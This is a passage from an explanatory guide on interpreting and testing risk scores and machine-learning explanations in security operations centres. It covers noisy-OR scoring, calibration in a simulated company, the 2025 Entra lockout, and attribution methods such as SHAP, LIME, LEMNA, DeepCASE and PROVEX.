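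This score can be explained exactly, without a second model to approximate the first, because it is calculated only from the signals and their weights. An analyst can recompute the 0.70 and see that without the forwarding rule, the risk would have been 0.4 and the account would have raised no alert.

An exact explanation needs every input, including a few that are easy to leave out. In Canale's system, risk halves every six hours. If the forwarding rule appeared an hour after the sign-in, the first 0.4 would have fallen to about 0.36, and the total would be 0.68, too low for an alert. The weights also depend on how often each detection rule fires. In the version Canale recommends, a signal of strength s from a rule that fires f times a day has a weight of s / (1 + f/10), so a signal of strength 0.8 from a rule that fires ten times a day has a weight of only 0.4. Another version passes 40%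 of a signal's weight on to connected accounts and devices, so an explanation of the accountant's score would have to include something that happened on her laptop.

Even here, there is no exact answer to how much of the 0.70 each signal contributed. Removing the sign-in lowers the risk by 0.2 and removing the forwarding rule lowers it by 0.3, which leaves 0.2 that depends on both signals together. Dividing the whole score between them requires choosing how to split that 0.2.

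### Testing the scores in a simulated company

Knowing how a system arrived at a score of 0.70 doesn't tell an analyst whether 70% of alerts with that score are attacks. To find out, someone needs to know whether each alert was an attack, which is hard in a real company. Canale built a simulated company instead, modelled on what Google has published about its own infrastructure. It has 200 employees with 343 devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Its 35 log sources produce about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an outage, and labelled the events so that the right answers were known. The detection methods had 12 hours to learn what was normal before scoring began.

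These methods have an easier task in the simulation than they would at a real company. Every system keeps logs, and the records of who owns which device are complete. The simulated employees also behave far more alike than real people do. The company suffers about 35 attacks a day, which is unrealistically high for 200 people, so a much larger share of its alerts are real than at an actual company. Canale accepts that the good results are best cases. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had played the attackers, the same methods detected the testers' activity only once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day.

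The combined risk scores were poor probabilities. Noisy-OR with the discount for frequently firing rules had a Brier score of 0.24. About 62% of that method's alerts in the main runs were real attacks, so giving every alert a score of 0.62 would have done slightly better, at about 0.23. The scores were also too high on average, because the system raises no alert below 0.7. They were still decent for ranking. With an allowance of ten false alarms a day, the method found 49% of attacks, while plain noisy-OR found 10%.

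A second method, which spread risk between connected accounts and used rules tuned to the company, had a better Brier score of 0.10. That doesn't establish that its probabilities were better calibrated, because Canale scored each method only on the alerts that method raised. A method whose alerts are nearly all real can get a low Brier score by giving every alert a high probability.

Canale also asked two of Google's Gemini models to judge alerts and state how confident they were. Their Brier scores were 0.25 and 0.18, so the first did no better than if it had stated a confidence of 0.5 every time. Canale also fine-tuned a smaller open model for the task, and every version of it gave a confidence of 0.9 on every alert because all the example answers in its training data contained that number. A rule that lets a model close an alert only at a confidence of 0.9 or more would have stopped none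 of its closures.

Canale suggests leaving confidence out of the training examples and computing it separately, for instance from the probability the model assigns to the words of its verdict, then calibrating the result on alerts the model hasn't seen. The study didn't test this. Until a vendor can show that it computes and calibrates confidence in a similar way, a SOC should treat a stated confidence as text the model generated, and check it against the SOC's own past alerts before using it to close any.

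### Unfamiliar software and unfamiliar attacks

What a score means can also change when the organisation or its software changes, even if no attacker is trying to manipulate it. In one of Canale's examples, which used real Windows files, a model called MalConv read the raw bytes of each file and scored how likely it was to be malware. Files above a cut-off would go to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a suspicious program to see what it does. Only 0.09% of harmless files scored above the cut-off when they were made with build tools (the software that turns source code into a program) represented in the training data, compared with 29.9% of those made with Microsoft's build tools, which Canale had kept out of that data.

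For every 10,000 harmless files, MalConv would cause 9 needless checks if the software was familiar and 2,990 if it was not. The scores didn't show that the results for unfamiliar software were unreliable, since 18% of those harmless files scored above 0.999. The model had apparently learned to recognise the build tools behind the harmless files in its training data, and it treated their absence as a sign of malware. A different model, which used features of each file's structure, performed well on the same files. So the problem was what MalConv had learned to measure, and a SOC that tested it only on familiar software would have concluded that it was almost always right.

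Time can have a similar effect. Canale trained another model on three months of files and ran it on the next eleven months. It still ranked a random piece of malware above a random harmless file more than 99.8% of the time. But the cut-off that should have flagged 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. An analyst who watched only the ranking measure would have missed a sixfold rise in false alarms.

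In the simulated company, new software weakened the scores even though no model changed. A program that nobody has run before is a useful warning sign if new programs are rare. When the company began installing 300 harmless new programs a day, the discount for common signals removed almost all of that warning's weight, and the method's detection rate for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

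The largest gap came with unfamiliar attacks. Canale tuned the detection rules on 16 of the 26 types of attack and wrote the other ten afterwards. The full system adds records of normal behaviour to the tuned rules, combines the signals into risk scores, and uses Gemini 4 to review some of the alerts. It found 113 of 128 attacks of the 16 familiar types (88%) but 14 of 81 attacks of the ten types written later (17%).

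Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Three of the ten later types involve copying unusually large amounts of data, and the system initially had no measurement that would reveal this, so they might have gone undetected even if Canale had written them first. The system found 61% of attacks overall, but that figure depends almost entirely on the mix of old and new types in the test. Either way, a vendor should be able to tell a buyer which attacks its developers had in mind when they tuned the product, and how well it detected the others.

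### When the score's input is wrong

In April 2025, Microsoft Entra ID, which handles sign-ins for Microsoft's business customers, locked people at many organisations out of their accounts. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), published on *Office 365 for IT Pros*, a site for administrators, describes one case first-hand. The writer's account stopped working on the morning of Saturday 19 April. Entra listed it as risky and gave "leaked credentials" as the reason.

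Entra's risk levels (low, medium and high) express how confident Microsoft is that an unauthorised party knows a user's credentials. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *What are risk detections?* already listed leaked credentials among the detections that always count as high risk. Microsoft now explains the rating by saying it has "found proof" of the leak. It says the system compares stolen passwords with the ones its customers currently use and reports only confirmed matches, so the detection is "not a heuristic or probabilistic signal".

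In this case there was no such match. According to a statement Microsoft's support staff sent to customers, reproduced by Office 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft noticed on 18 April that its internal logs contained some users' refresh tokens, which are codes that let a person stay signed in without entering the password again. The logs should have held only metadata about the tokens. Microsoft invalidated the tokens as a precaution, and doing so "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone had gained unauthorised access to the tokens.

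Microsoft's statement dates the alerts to 20 April, a day after the writer's account was blocked, and Office 365 for IT Pros couldn't explain the difference. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* also reported that customers were getting different explanations. But Microsoft itself admits the cause in the statement, which fits the order of events in the writer's logs.

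The reason Entra displayed was faithful, in that the account's leaked-credentials record did lead to the block. But it was false, because the record came from Microsoft's clean-up rather than the discovery of a stolen password. Even a better explanation method could only have traced the block to the same record. The high risk level didn't help either, since Entra gives that level to every leaked-credentials record, whether or not the record is sound.

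The evidence against the record came from other sources. According to TechRadar, some administrators suspected a mistake because the affected accounts had passwords that weren't used anywhere else. The audit log for the writer's account showed that a Microsoft component called MACE Credential Revocation had cancelled the existing sign-ins at 05:01 UTC. An analyst who found the same entry on several unrelated accounts within a few hours would have had good reason to suspect a fault at Microsoft before concluding that all their passwords had leaked.

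## Choose how to explain a scoring model

Methods for explaining a scoring model don't check whether its input is true, so none would have caught Entra's false record. They differ in what they need to run. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations to extract private data, lists the extra resources a method may use, such as reference data, training examples or the model's gradients. A SOC that can only send alerts to a vendor's tool and read the scores can't get the gradients or training examples, so the vendor would have to run any method that needs them.

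The methods are easier to compare on an invented model that scores sign-ins on whether the device and the country are new. The score is 0.1 if neither is new, 0.2 if only one is, and 0.9 if both are. The model has learned to give a high score only to the combination, because travellers usually bring their own laptops and people with new laptops usually sign in from home. The SOC escalates any sign-in that scores 0.4 or more.

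### Rules and additive models

This model needs no explanation method because anyone can read its four scores. A detection rule can be just as clear. In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov wrote a rule that raises an alert when a single address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second, which suggests someone is scanning the network. Reading the rule requires no extra computation.

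People usually have to write such rules, but *IDSForge* (2026) presents a system that learns them from harmless traffic. For each server, the system learns the ranges that the features of normal connections fall into, and it flags any connection that matches none of its rules. To explain the alert, it finds the nearest rule and lists the conditions that the connection broke. An analyst might learn that a connection looked like an ordinary backup except that it lasted nine hours. This describes only part of the real detection logic, because the connection also failed to match every other rule, and a rule almost as near might have produced a different list.

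An additive model gives each feature its own points and adds them up. An additive version of the sign-in model could start at 0.1 and add 0.4 for a new device and 0.4 for a new country. Logistic regression also adds points, but on a scale called log-odds, where the same addition can have different effects on the probability. Adding 1 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but 0.01 only to about 0.03. Most alerts are harmless, so many scores lie near the bottom of the range, where an analyst who reads the points as percentages will overestimate their effect.

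The additive version can't reproduce the original scores, because the two features affect those scores mostly in combination. Its designer could include a term for the pair, so that each feature adds 0.1 to the score and the pair adds another 0.6. The model stays readable with a handful of these terms, but 135 features form 9,045 pairs.

### LIME

When a model is too large to read, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a small model that approximates it near a single alert. It makes many altered copies of the alert, runs the large model on each one, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME only needs to run the large model, and those runs, often several hundred per alert, take up most of the computation.

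The sign-in model allows only four combinations. If they all count equally, LIME gives a new device and a new country coefficients of 0.4 each. The linear model is then off by 0.15 on all four scores, and gives the suspicious sign-in 0.75 instead of 0.9. If the copies closest to the suspicious sign-in count for more, both coefficients rise towards 0.7. Neither weighting is wrong, so the explanation depends on a choice that the analyst probably never sees.

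The error of 0.15 shows that a straight line fits this model poorly, so a vendor that displays LIME's coefficients should display the error beside them.

### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the alert's score and a baseline score. The Shapley value of feature i is:

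φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S have the alert's values. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i is added to S. The first bracket weights that change by the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

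Two features can be added in two orders. If the new device comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.2, which adds 0.1. If it comes after the new country, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, which adds 0.7. The average is 0.4, and the same calculation gives the new country 0.4. The two averages add up to 0.8, the full difference between the baseline and the score.

The same rule applies to Canale's risk score of 0.70, of which 0.2 depended on both signals together. Each signal gets half of that 0.2, so the sign-in receives 0.3 in total and the forwarding rule 0.4.

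But "0.4 each" doesn't show how either feature affects the score in the sign-in model. Alone, each adds only 0.1, and removing either from the suspicious sign-in subtracts 0.7. The additive version of the model has the same Shapley values but can give different scores. Suppose the accountant's IT department confirms that it recorded her usual laptop as new by mistake. The corrected score is 0.2 in the original model, so the SOC can close the alert. In the additive version it is 0.5, which still calls for escalation. An analyst who sees two bars of 0.4 can't tell which model produced them. Here, reporting the interaction separately, with 0.1 for each feature and 0.6 for the pair, lets the analyst tell them apart.

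An exact calculation needs a score for every possible set of features. Two features form four sets, but 30 form more than a billion. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample, or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

### Why the baseline matters

To calculate v(S), SHAP has to run the model with some features missing, but most models need a value for every feature, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from a reference dataset. In Eriksson and Grov's illustration, a connection's source address looks influential because the connection scores 0.1 when a random value replaces the address, and 0.6 or 0.7 when the address stays and random values replace other fields.

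The choice of reference data can change the explanation completely. So far, the reference for the sign-in model has been an office worker on a known device in the usual country. Suppose the vendor instead uses the company's travelling sales team, who are always in a new country but carry known laptops. The baseline is now 0.2. A new country adds nothing, because every reference sign-in already has one, while a new device adds 0.7. The Shapley values for the same sign-in and the same model change from 0.4 each to 0.7 for the new device and 0 for the new country.

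Both answers are correct, because the first explains why the score is higher than an office worker's and the second explains why it is higher than a salesperson's. For a sign-in alert, the most useful reference is often the same user's earlier sign-ins, because analysts usually want to know what is unusual for that person. The SOC should include whichever reference data it chooses in its records for auditors, because a routine update to that data could otherwise look like a change in the model.

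### Gradient methods

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly. Software can calculate the gradients for all of a neural network's inputs in one pass back from the output. This is quick but requires access to the model's internals.

To apply this to the sign-in model, we can treat "new device" and "new country" as numbers d and c between 0 and 1, so the score is 0.1 + 0.1d + 0.1c + 0.6dc. The gradient for each feature is 0.7 at the suspicious sign-in and 0.1 at the baseline, so a plain gradient describes only one point. It can also mislead when a network is very sure of its verdict, because small changes may then have no effect on the score, giving a decisive feature a gradient of zero. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, describe this as the "zero gradient" problem.

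Integrated Gradients deals with both problems by following a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the alert x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the result by how far the feature moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the alert. In the sign-in model, the gradient for a new device rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.7 along the line, so its average is 0.4. The result matches the Shapley value and depends on the baseline in the same way. But the line passes through sign-ins from a half-new device, which doesn't exist, so the method suits quantities such as bytes sent better than yes-or-no facts.

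DeepLIFT also compares the alert with a reference input. It records how much each unit in the network differs between the two and passes those differences back to the inputs layer by layer. This takes roughly one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients usually takes dozens. Neither method suits ordinary decision trees, whose scores jump from one value to another and have no useful gradient.

A SOC with full access to a neural network can choose among all these methods. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) applied LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to a neural network that prioritises alerts from the SOC at TalTech, a university in Estonia. Analysts there helped identify the features a good classification should use. A SOC can compare the attributions with such a list, but an explanation that differs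 from the list can still be correct, because the model may use other features.

### Why security data is awkward

Many features in security data depend on one another. *HiFi-XAI* points out that packet size, protocol and connection duration are highly correlated, so changing one while leaving the others alone can produce traffic that could never occur. In a sign-in record, the altered copy might list the city as Lisbon and the country as Germany. When LIME and SHAP use such copies, they describe how the model handles inputs unlike anything in its training data, which may have little to do with how it handled the real alert. If several features record nearly the same thing, such as the country, time zone and network provider for a single trip, SHAP may also divide the credit among them and make each look unimportant.

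Other security data comes in sequences, such as the bytes of a program or the commands in a session. An item's meaning depends on the order and on the items around it, so even an accurate weight for a single byte can be useless.

Feature names are another obstacle. Eriksson and Grov showed SOC staff a SHAP table for an alert about network scanning. Its top three entries were "proto" (value "ipv6-no", importance 0.18), "Sttl 254" and "swin 0". The table included descriptions, but "No next header for IPv6" gives an analyst little idea what to check. The rule for a comparable alert referred to more than 50 requests in a second from one address, which an analyst can look for in the logs.

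LEMNA was an early response to dependent features and sequences. Like LIME, it makes altered copies of an input (500 in the main tests) and imitates the model's scores. It differs in fitting a mixture of six linear models and using the one that best matches the area around the input. It also limits how much the weights of neighbouring features can differ:

Σ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁| ≤ S

Here βⱼ is the weight of feature j, and S is a limit that the user sets. A low limit gives neighbouring features similar weights. In a negative product review, the method can then select the phrase "not worth the price" where LIME might select only "not".

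Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a model that detects malicious PDF files and on four models that find where functions begin in program code. LEMNA's typical error in imitating the function models' scores was between 0.01 and 0.02, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 for LIME. For the PDF model, LEMNA's error was 0.026 and LIME's was 0.118. When Guo and colleagues removed the five bytes that LEMNA ranked highest, out of up to 200, the function models gave their original classification in at most a quarter of cases. On PDF files, LIME did no better than choosing features at random. Guo and colleagues also tried SHAP and found it very slow and less accurate than LIME on these tasks.

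The limit on neighbouring weights helps only if related features sit side by side, as bytes do. The 135 PDF features aren't ordered this way, and Guo and colleagues set the limit, S, so high for them that it can have had little effect. The gain on PDFs must have come mainly from using several linear models. Each explanation took about ten seconds. At that rate, a SOC with 24,000 alerts a day, the low end of the range at Yang and colleagues' supercomputing centre, would need about 67 hours of computing to explain each day's alerts. The SOC could spread the work over several processors or explain only some of the alerts.

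LEMNA may be more useful to the people who build a model than to those who triage its alerts. In one case, a model missed the start of a function because the two bytes before it normally occur in the middle of a function. Guo and colleagues made new training examples by replacing such misleading features with random values. After retraining, the PDF model's errors on about 3,000 test files fell from 41 to 15. Guo and colleagues don't make clear whether the errors they corrected came from those same test files, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

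*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) addresses both feature dependence and obscure feature names. The paper's framework, EXP-SEC, first isolates the packets that probably caused an alert. It then explains the score using groups of features, which can overlap and differ in importance. For example, the duration of a connection could belong to both a timing group and a data volume group. Finally, the framework translates the result into terms that a SOC analyst would use.

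Kumar and Thing compared EXP-SEC with xNIDS, which they consider the best earlier framework for explaining network detectors. EXP-SEC did better on measures that account for groups and their overlap, which it was designed to handle. The two performed about the same on standard measures for individual features, including accuracy and stability. The case for adopting EXP-SEC therefore depends largely on whether analysts benefit from the groups and the translation, which none of these measures can determine.

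### Nearest past cases

Analysts often want to know how the SOC handled similar alerts before. The simplest method measures the distance between a new alert and every alert that analysts have already judged, then returns the closest few with their verdicts. It takes little compute, and its output is easy to understand. But if a neural network made the decision and a separate search found the cases afterwards, they may have nothing to do with the decision.

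A tool can explain a decision with the same examples it used to make it. XSEC, the system in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), learns typical examples of each class and, for each example, a mask that selects the relevant features. It classifies an alert by its similarity to these examples and uses that similarity to explain the result.

DeepCASE also bases its decisions on past cases, using labels that analysts give to groups of similar event sequences. For each new event, the system described in *DEEPCASE*, by van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, takes up to ten earlier events from the same device within the past day. A neural network tries to predict the new event from them and learns to give each earlier event an attention weight. These weights add up to 1, and DeepCASE uses them to form the groups. Analysts typically check ten cases before labelling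 a group. A new event goes to an analyst if it fits no group or the network can't predict it confidently.

The attention weights indicate which earlier events helped the network predict the new one, but DeepCASE classifies the new event as harmless or not based on the label an analyst gave its group. To understand why DeepCASE filtered an event, an analyst therefore needs to see the sampled cases and the reasons for their label, as well as the weights.

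Van Ede and colleagues tested DeepCASE on five months of data from the security company Lastline, where three of them worked. After one month of labelling, the system classified 87% of the later events automatically. It put 47 events in too low a risk category, less than 0.001% of those it classified. That percentage is small partly because most of the roughly six million events carried no risk. The system labelled 32 of the 18,640 medium-risk events (0.17%) as no risk. One mistake was the first detection of a backdoor called Bladabindi, on a device with no earlier events for the method to use.

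The original tests didn't establish whether DeepCASE's weights picked out the right events. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, using five weeks of alerts from an educational institution. No real incidents had occurred in that period, so they added alerts from ten replayed attacks. An expert from the SOC rated how relevant each earlier event was to the attack alerts, and Teuwen and colleagues compared the ratings with the weights.

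About a quarter of DeepCASE's explanations were identical to the expert's. On the unfiltered data, about 30% were very different, with a similarity of 0.25 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The match improved after Teuwen and colleagues removed alerts from noisy detection rules. But a second expert agreed with the first only about as well as DeepCASE did, so a mismatch doesn't prove that DeepCASE was wrong. The experts had the most difficulty when none of the earlier events was relevant. DeepCASE can't express this, because its weights must add up to 1 even if the right weight for every event is zero.

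### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual method looks for a small change to the input that would change the verdict. It requires many runs of the model, a definition of "small" and a list of possible changes. For the suspicious sign-in, either a known device or the usual country would bring the score down to 0.2, below the cut-off. In the additive version, neither change alone is enough. So a counterfactual distinguishes the two models even though their Shapley values are identical, and the analyst can see that confirming one fact would be enough to change the first model's verdict.

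*CANDICE*, by Li, Du and colleagues, also applies counterfactual explanation to network traffic, in a framework for detectors based on deep learning. It is hard to define which changes to traffic are possible, because an altered connection must still obey the rules of its protocol.

If a sign-in scores 0.401, just above the cut-off, almost any change will reverse the verdict, including one that has nothing to do with why the score was high. Hundreds of equally small changes may do so, and the tool must choose which to display. Even a sensible counterfactual shows only what would change the model's verdict, and an attacker may be able to meet its condition, as with the copied laptop identifier in the Lisbon example.

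### Subgraphs of linked events

Some detectors work on a graph of a computer's activity, in which the points are programs, files and network addresses, and the links are events, such as one program starting another. *Kairos* (2023) introduced one such detector, KAIROS, which needs no prior knowledge of attacks. It learns from past activity to predict the type of the next event between two points, and it rates an event as more anomalous the worse its prediction was. When enough anomalous events involve the same programs or files over time, KAIROS raises an alert and draws a small graph of the activity. This graph shows what happened but not which links drove the score.

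*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds that information. The system takes the 25 most anomalous events in each 15-minute window. GraphMask then learns a weight from 0 to 1 for each link to find a small set of links that is enough to keep the anomaly score high. Two further methods explain individual events for up to 20 suspicious programs or files in each window. One samples many possible sets of links, because several different sets may explain the same alert. Methods that return a single set sometimes returned different links when Dhanuka and Rastogi changed only the starting values.

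Dhanuka and Rastogi tested PROVEX on one attack from a 2018 dataset produced for DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the attack, the web server nginx started a command shell, which wrote a file and contacted an outside address. They removed single links and ran KAIROS again.

| Link removed | Importance (GraphMask) | Fall in anomaly score | Alert remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts shell | 0.85 | 78% | No |
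| Shell writes file | 0.79 | 52% | No |
| Shell contacts outside address | 0.72 | 41% | No |
| Login service writes to log | 0.12 | 3% | Yes |
| Scheduled task writes temporary file | 0.08 | 1% | Yes |

The ranking matches the effect on the score. But the first three falls add up to 171%, so they can't be shares of the score. These links matter in combination, as the new device and the new country do, so an analyst shouldn't read 0.85 as 85% of the reason for the alert.

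Removing all the selected links lowered the model's output by 0.82 on average, while keeping only those links lowered it by 0.15. Both results suggest that PROVEX found most of what influenced KAIROS's output. The second measure, sufficiency, needs careful interpretation because elsewhere in the paper Dhanuka and Rastogi define it so that higher values are better.

This evidence comes from a single attack, and Dhanuka and Rastogi didn't run a formal study with analysts or measure how stable the explanations were. PROVEX calculates its uncertainty about each link but leaves this out of the report that analysts receive. PROVEX also explained false alarms as readily as real ones. After the attack, KAIROS flagged some rare but harmless activity, and PROVEX correctly highlighted the links that had made it look unusual.

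Speed could be a problem in a busy SOC. GraphMask takes one to two seconds per event, so explaining the attack's five windows would take about two to four minutes if it handled the events one at a time. The other methods add several seconds for each event they explain. These delays are acceptable for an investigation, but too long for every alert in a long queue.

### Matching the method to the tool

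A SOC will often need two explanation methods because analysts and auditors ask different questions about the same score. For a sign-in model, a counterfactual and SHAP with interactions make a good pair. With any method, the SOC still has to test whether the explanations match the model.

| Type of tool | Question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rule or small additive model | Why did this alert fire? | Read the rule or the points | Misses combinations that nobody included |
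| Vendor's model that returns only a score | Which features influenced this score? | LIME, with its error | Results depend on how it alters and weights the copies |
| Decision-tree model with named features | Why is this score higher than normal for this user? | SHAP, with interactions and the user's own history as reference | Depends on the reference data and can hide combinations |
| Neural network whose internals are accessible | Which measurements pushed the score up? | Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT | Depends on the baseline and suits yes-or-no features poorly |
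| Neural network that reads bytes or commands | Which part of the sequence mattered? | LEMNA | Groups only neighbouring items and takes about ten seconds |
| Neural network that scores network traffic | Which group of related features mattered? | EXP-SEC | No clear advantage on standard measures |
| Alert filter with a labelled history | How did analysts judge similar alerts? | Nearest past cases, as in DeepCASE | Repeats old mistakes and fails without relevant history |
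| Any scoring model with a cut-off | What would have changed the verdict? | Counterfactual | May propose impossible or irrelevant changes |
| Detector that uses a graph of system events | Which linked events drove the alert? | Subgraph, as in PROVEX | Tested on one attack, and slow for long queues |

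## Test whether a feature explanation matches the model

A reviewer can check a feature attribution by changing the features it ranks highest and running the model again. A customer can run this test and most related ones by sending altered alerts to the tool and reading the scores. Two tests, randomising the model's weights and planting a cue in its training data, require access that usually only the vendor has, so a customer may have to ask the vendor for the results.

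A hypothetical model scores activity on an email account from eight yes-or-no features. The score starts at 0.05. A new forwarding rule adds 0.30. A new device and a new country add 0.05 each, and having both adds another 0.40. Five minor features, including an unusual hour and a new browser, add 0.02 each. An alert with all eight features scores 0.95. With an account that has none of the features as the baseline, SHAP assigns 0.30 to the forwarding rule, 0.25 each to the new device and the new country, and 0.02 to each minor feature.

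### Remove the top-ranked features

The reviewer sets the three highest-ranked features to their normal values and measures how far the score falls. With SHAP's top three, it falls from 0.95 to 0.15, a drop of 0.80. For comparison, the reviewer does the same with many random sets of three features. Across the 56 possible sets for this alert, the average drop is 0.44.

Now suppose a second method ranks the new device, the unusual hour and the new browser highest. Removing them lowers the score by 0.49, about half its value. Removing random features lowers it by 0.44, so the method's top features affect the score only slightly more than random ones do.

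| Features tested | Score after removing them | Score when only they remain |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding rule, new device, new country | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| New device, unusual hour, new browser | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Three at random (average of all 56 sets) | 0.51 | 0.28 |

An explanation fails if removing its top features lowers the score no more than removing random ones. The random features must be chosen from those that are abnormal in the alert. Most features of a real alert are already normal, and removing those changes nothing, so choosing from all the features would make almost any explanation look good. The reviewer should repeat the test on a few hundred alerts, because one alert proves little.

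The test can reject a correct explanation when either of two features is enough to produce the score. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to any file that is on a blocklist or has a revoked signature. If a file meets both conditions, removing either one leaves the score at 0.9.

A closed alert already has a low score, so the reviewer has to reverse the test. If the explanation is that the accountant used a familiar laptop, replacing it with an unfamiliar one should raise the score. Some methods can't explain many low scores. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six methods on four neural networks, two that detect malicious Android apps, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that detects vulnerable code. Three of the methods, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, test altered copies of the input and need some of those copies to get the opposite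 verdict. With one of the Android detectors, only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their copies rated malicious. For many of the other harmless apps, the analyst would get an empty explanation. Because a tool that closes alerts mostly has to explain harmless verdicts, a reviewer should count the empty explanations early.

### Keep only the top-ranked features

Next, the reviewer keeps the top features and sets everything else to normal. SHAP's top three give a score of 0.85, close to the original 0.95. The second method's top three give 0.14, which is worse than random, because a new device adds little to the score without a new country. This test shows the mistake much more clearly than the removal test did.

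An explanation fails if the score moves far from the original, but it can pass while leaving out something important. In the blocklist example, the blocklist entry alone keeps the score at 0.9, so an explanation that omits the revoked signature would pass. A long enough list of features will also pass in any order, so the reviewer should set the number of features in advance.

### The objection that altered alerts are unrealistic

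In the invented model, any combination of the eight features could occur. In real records, some combinations are impossible. For example, a connection's largest packet can't be smaller than its average packet. Removing features can create impossible combinations, and so can the altered copies that LIME and SHAP make. If the score then falls, nobody can tell whether the features mattered or the model reacted oddly to an impossible record.

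Removing random features for comparison helps, because that also produces strange records. It only partly solves the problem, since the top features may be the ones whose removal breaks the most rules.

A better reply is to make the altered records obey the rules. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, wrote such rules for four public datasets of network traffic and changed four explanation methods to follow them as far as each allowed. They scored faithfulness by replacing top-ranked features with average values and correlating importance with the effect on the model. For LIME, this correlation changed sign in five of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved a neural network. Integrated Gradients scored better than DeepLIFT with the usual settings but worse with the new ones. The researchers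 also changed how LIME draws its copies, so the rules may not account for the whole difference. Still, a faithfulness score means little unless the vendor also states how it replaced the features.

It may seem better still to fill each gap only with values that occur alongside the remaining features in real data. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, show what this costs. Suppose a model computes its score g(B) from one feature, B, and ignores another, R. If SHAP fills gaps in this realistic way, the ignored feature receives:

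φ_R = ½ × ( E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)] )

The first term in the brackets is the average score of files that share this file's value of R, and the second is the average score of all files. Suppose the model uses only the randomness of a file's bytes, and the average score of all files is 0.1. If files with a certain section name average 0.5, the section name gets a credit of 0.2, although the model never uses it. In another dataset with the same overall average, where files with that name average 0.02, the name gets −0.04 and appears to be evidence that the file is harmless. Filling in missing features with values from unrelated files avoids this error but creates combinations that no real program would have.

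Another option is to remove the top features from the training data as well, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new model is trained on records without those features. But it is a different model, and it may learn to use other clues in the data instead. Its accuracy then stays high even if the explanation of the original model was correct.

None of these replies fully answers the objection. Testing a model on an impossible record does show how the model behaves, but a SOC mostly needs to know how it treats the alerts that actually arrive. A reasonable compromise is to replace a feature with a value from the same user's earlier activity and check the result against known rules.

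### Repeat the explanation, then change the alert slightly

The next test is to explain the same alert ten times and compare the top features. If the lists differ, an analyst who reads only one may be relying on features that were listed by chance. In Warnecke and colleagues' study, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA repeated fewer than half of their top features between runs, on average. On an Android detector that reads up to 520,000 program instructions, the overlap was 4% or less. Integrated Gradients gave identical results every time because it follows a fixed calculation.

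A vendor can make any method repeatable by fixing the random numbers it uses, but this doesn't make the output more accurate. Increasing the number of altered copies until the list of top features stops changing is better. Even then, the list depends on how the copies are made. Standard LIME repeated its top features perfectly in six of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' 12 comparisons, but the average overlap in those six fell to 0.575 with the rule-abiding version.

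Security models are often retrained, so a reviewer can also compare explanations across nearly identical models. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, trained Android malware detectors that differed only in their number of decision trees (98, 99, 100 or 101). Between detectors, the explanations from LIME and from SHAP each overlapped by about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, while LEMNA's overlapped by less than 0.4. LORE, which explains verdicts with rules, gave contradictory reasons for one app. Its rule for the 99-tree detector required that the app did not call a function for sending text messages, and its rule for the 100-tree detector required that it did, so at least one rule was wrong about the app.

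To test sensitivity, the reviewer makes a small change that shouldn't matter, such as moving a sign-in from 07:12 to 07:13, and confirms that the score stays the same. If the explanation changes a lot, it has failed, unless the model has a threshold at that minute and reaches the same score through a different calculation. A faithful explanation should change in that case.

A looser version of this test compares the explanations for different attacks of the same type. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports that SHAP's explanations varied more within an attack type than those of the logic-based method VoTE-XAI. But different features can lead a model to flag two attacks of the same type, so some of the variation may accurately reflect the model.

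Stability is also easy to achieve without explaining anything. Fan and colleagues give the example of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture. Its outlines would get excellent stability scores as explanations for an image classifier, even though it never uses the classifier. A security tool that always listed "new device" first would score equally well.

### Randomise the model's weights

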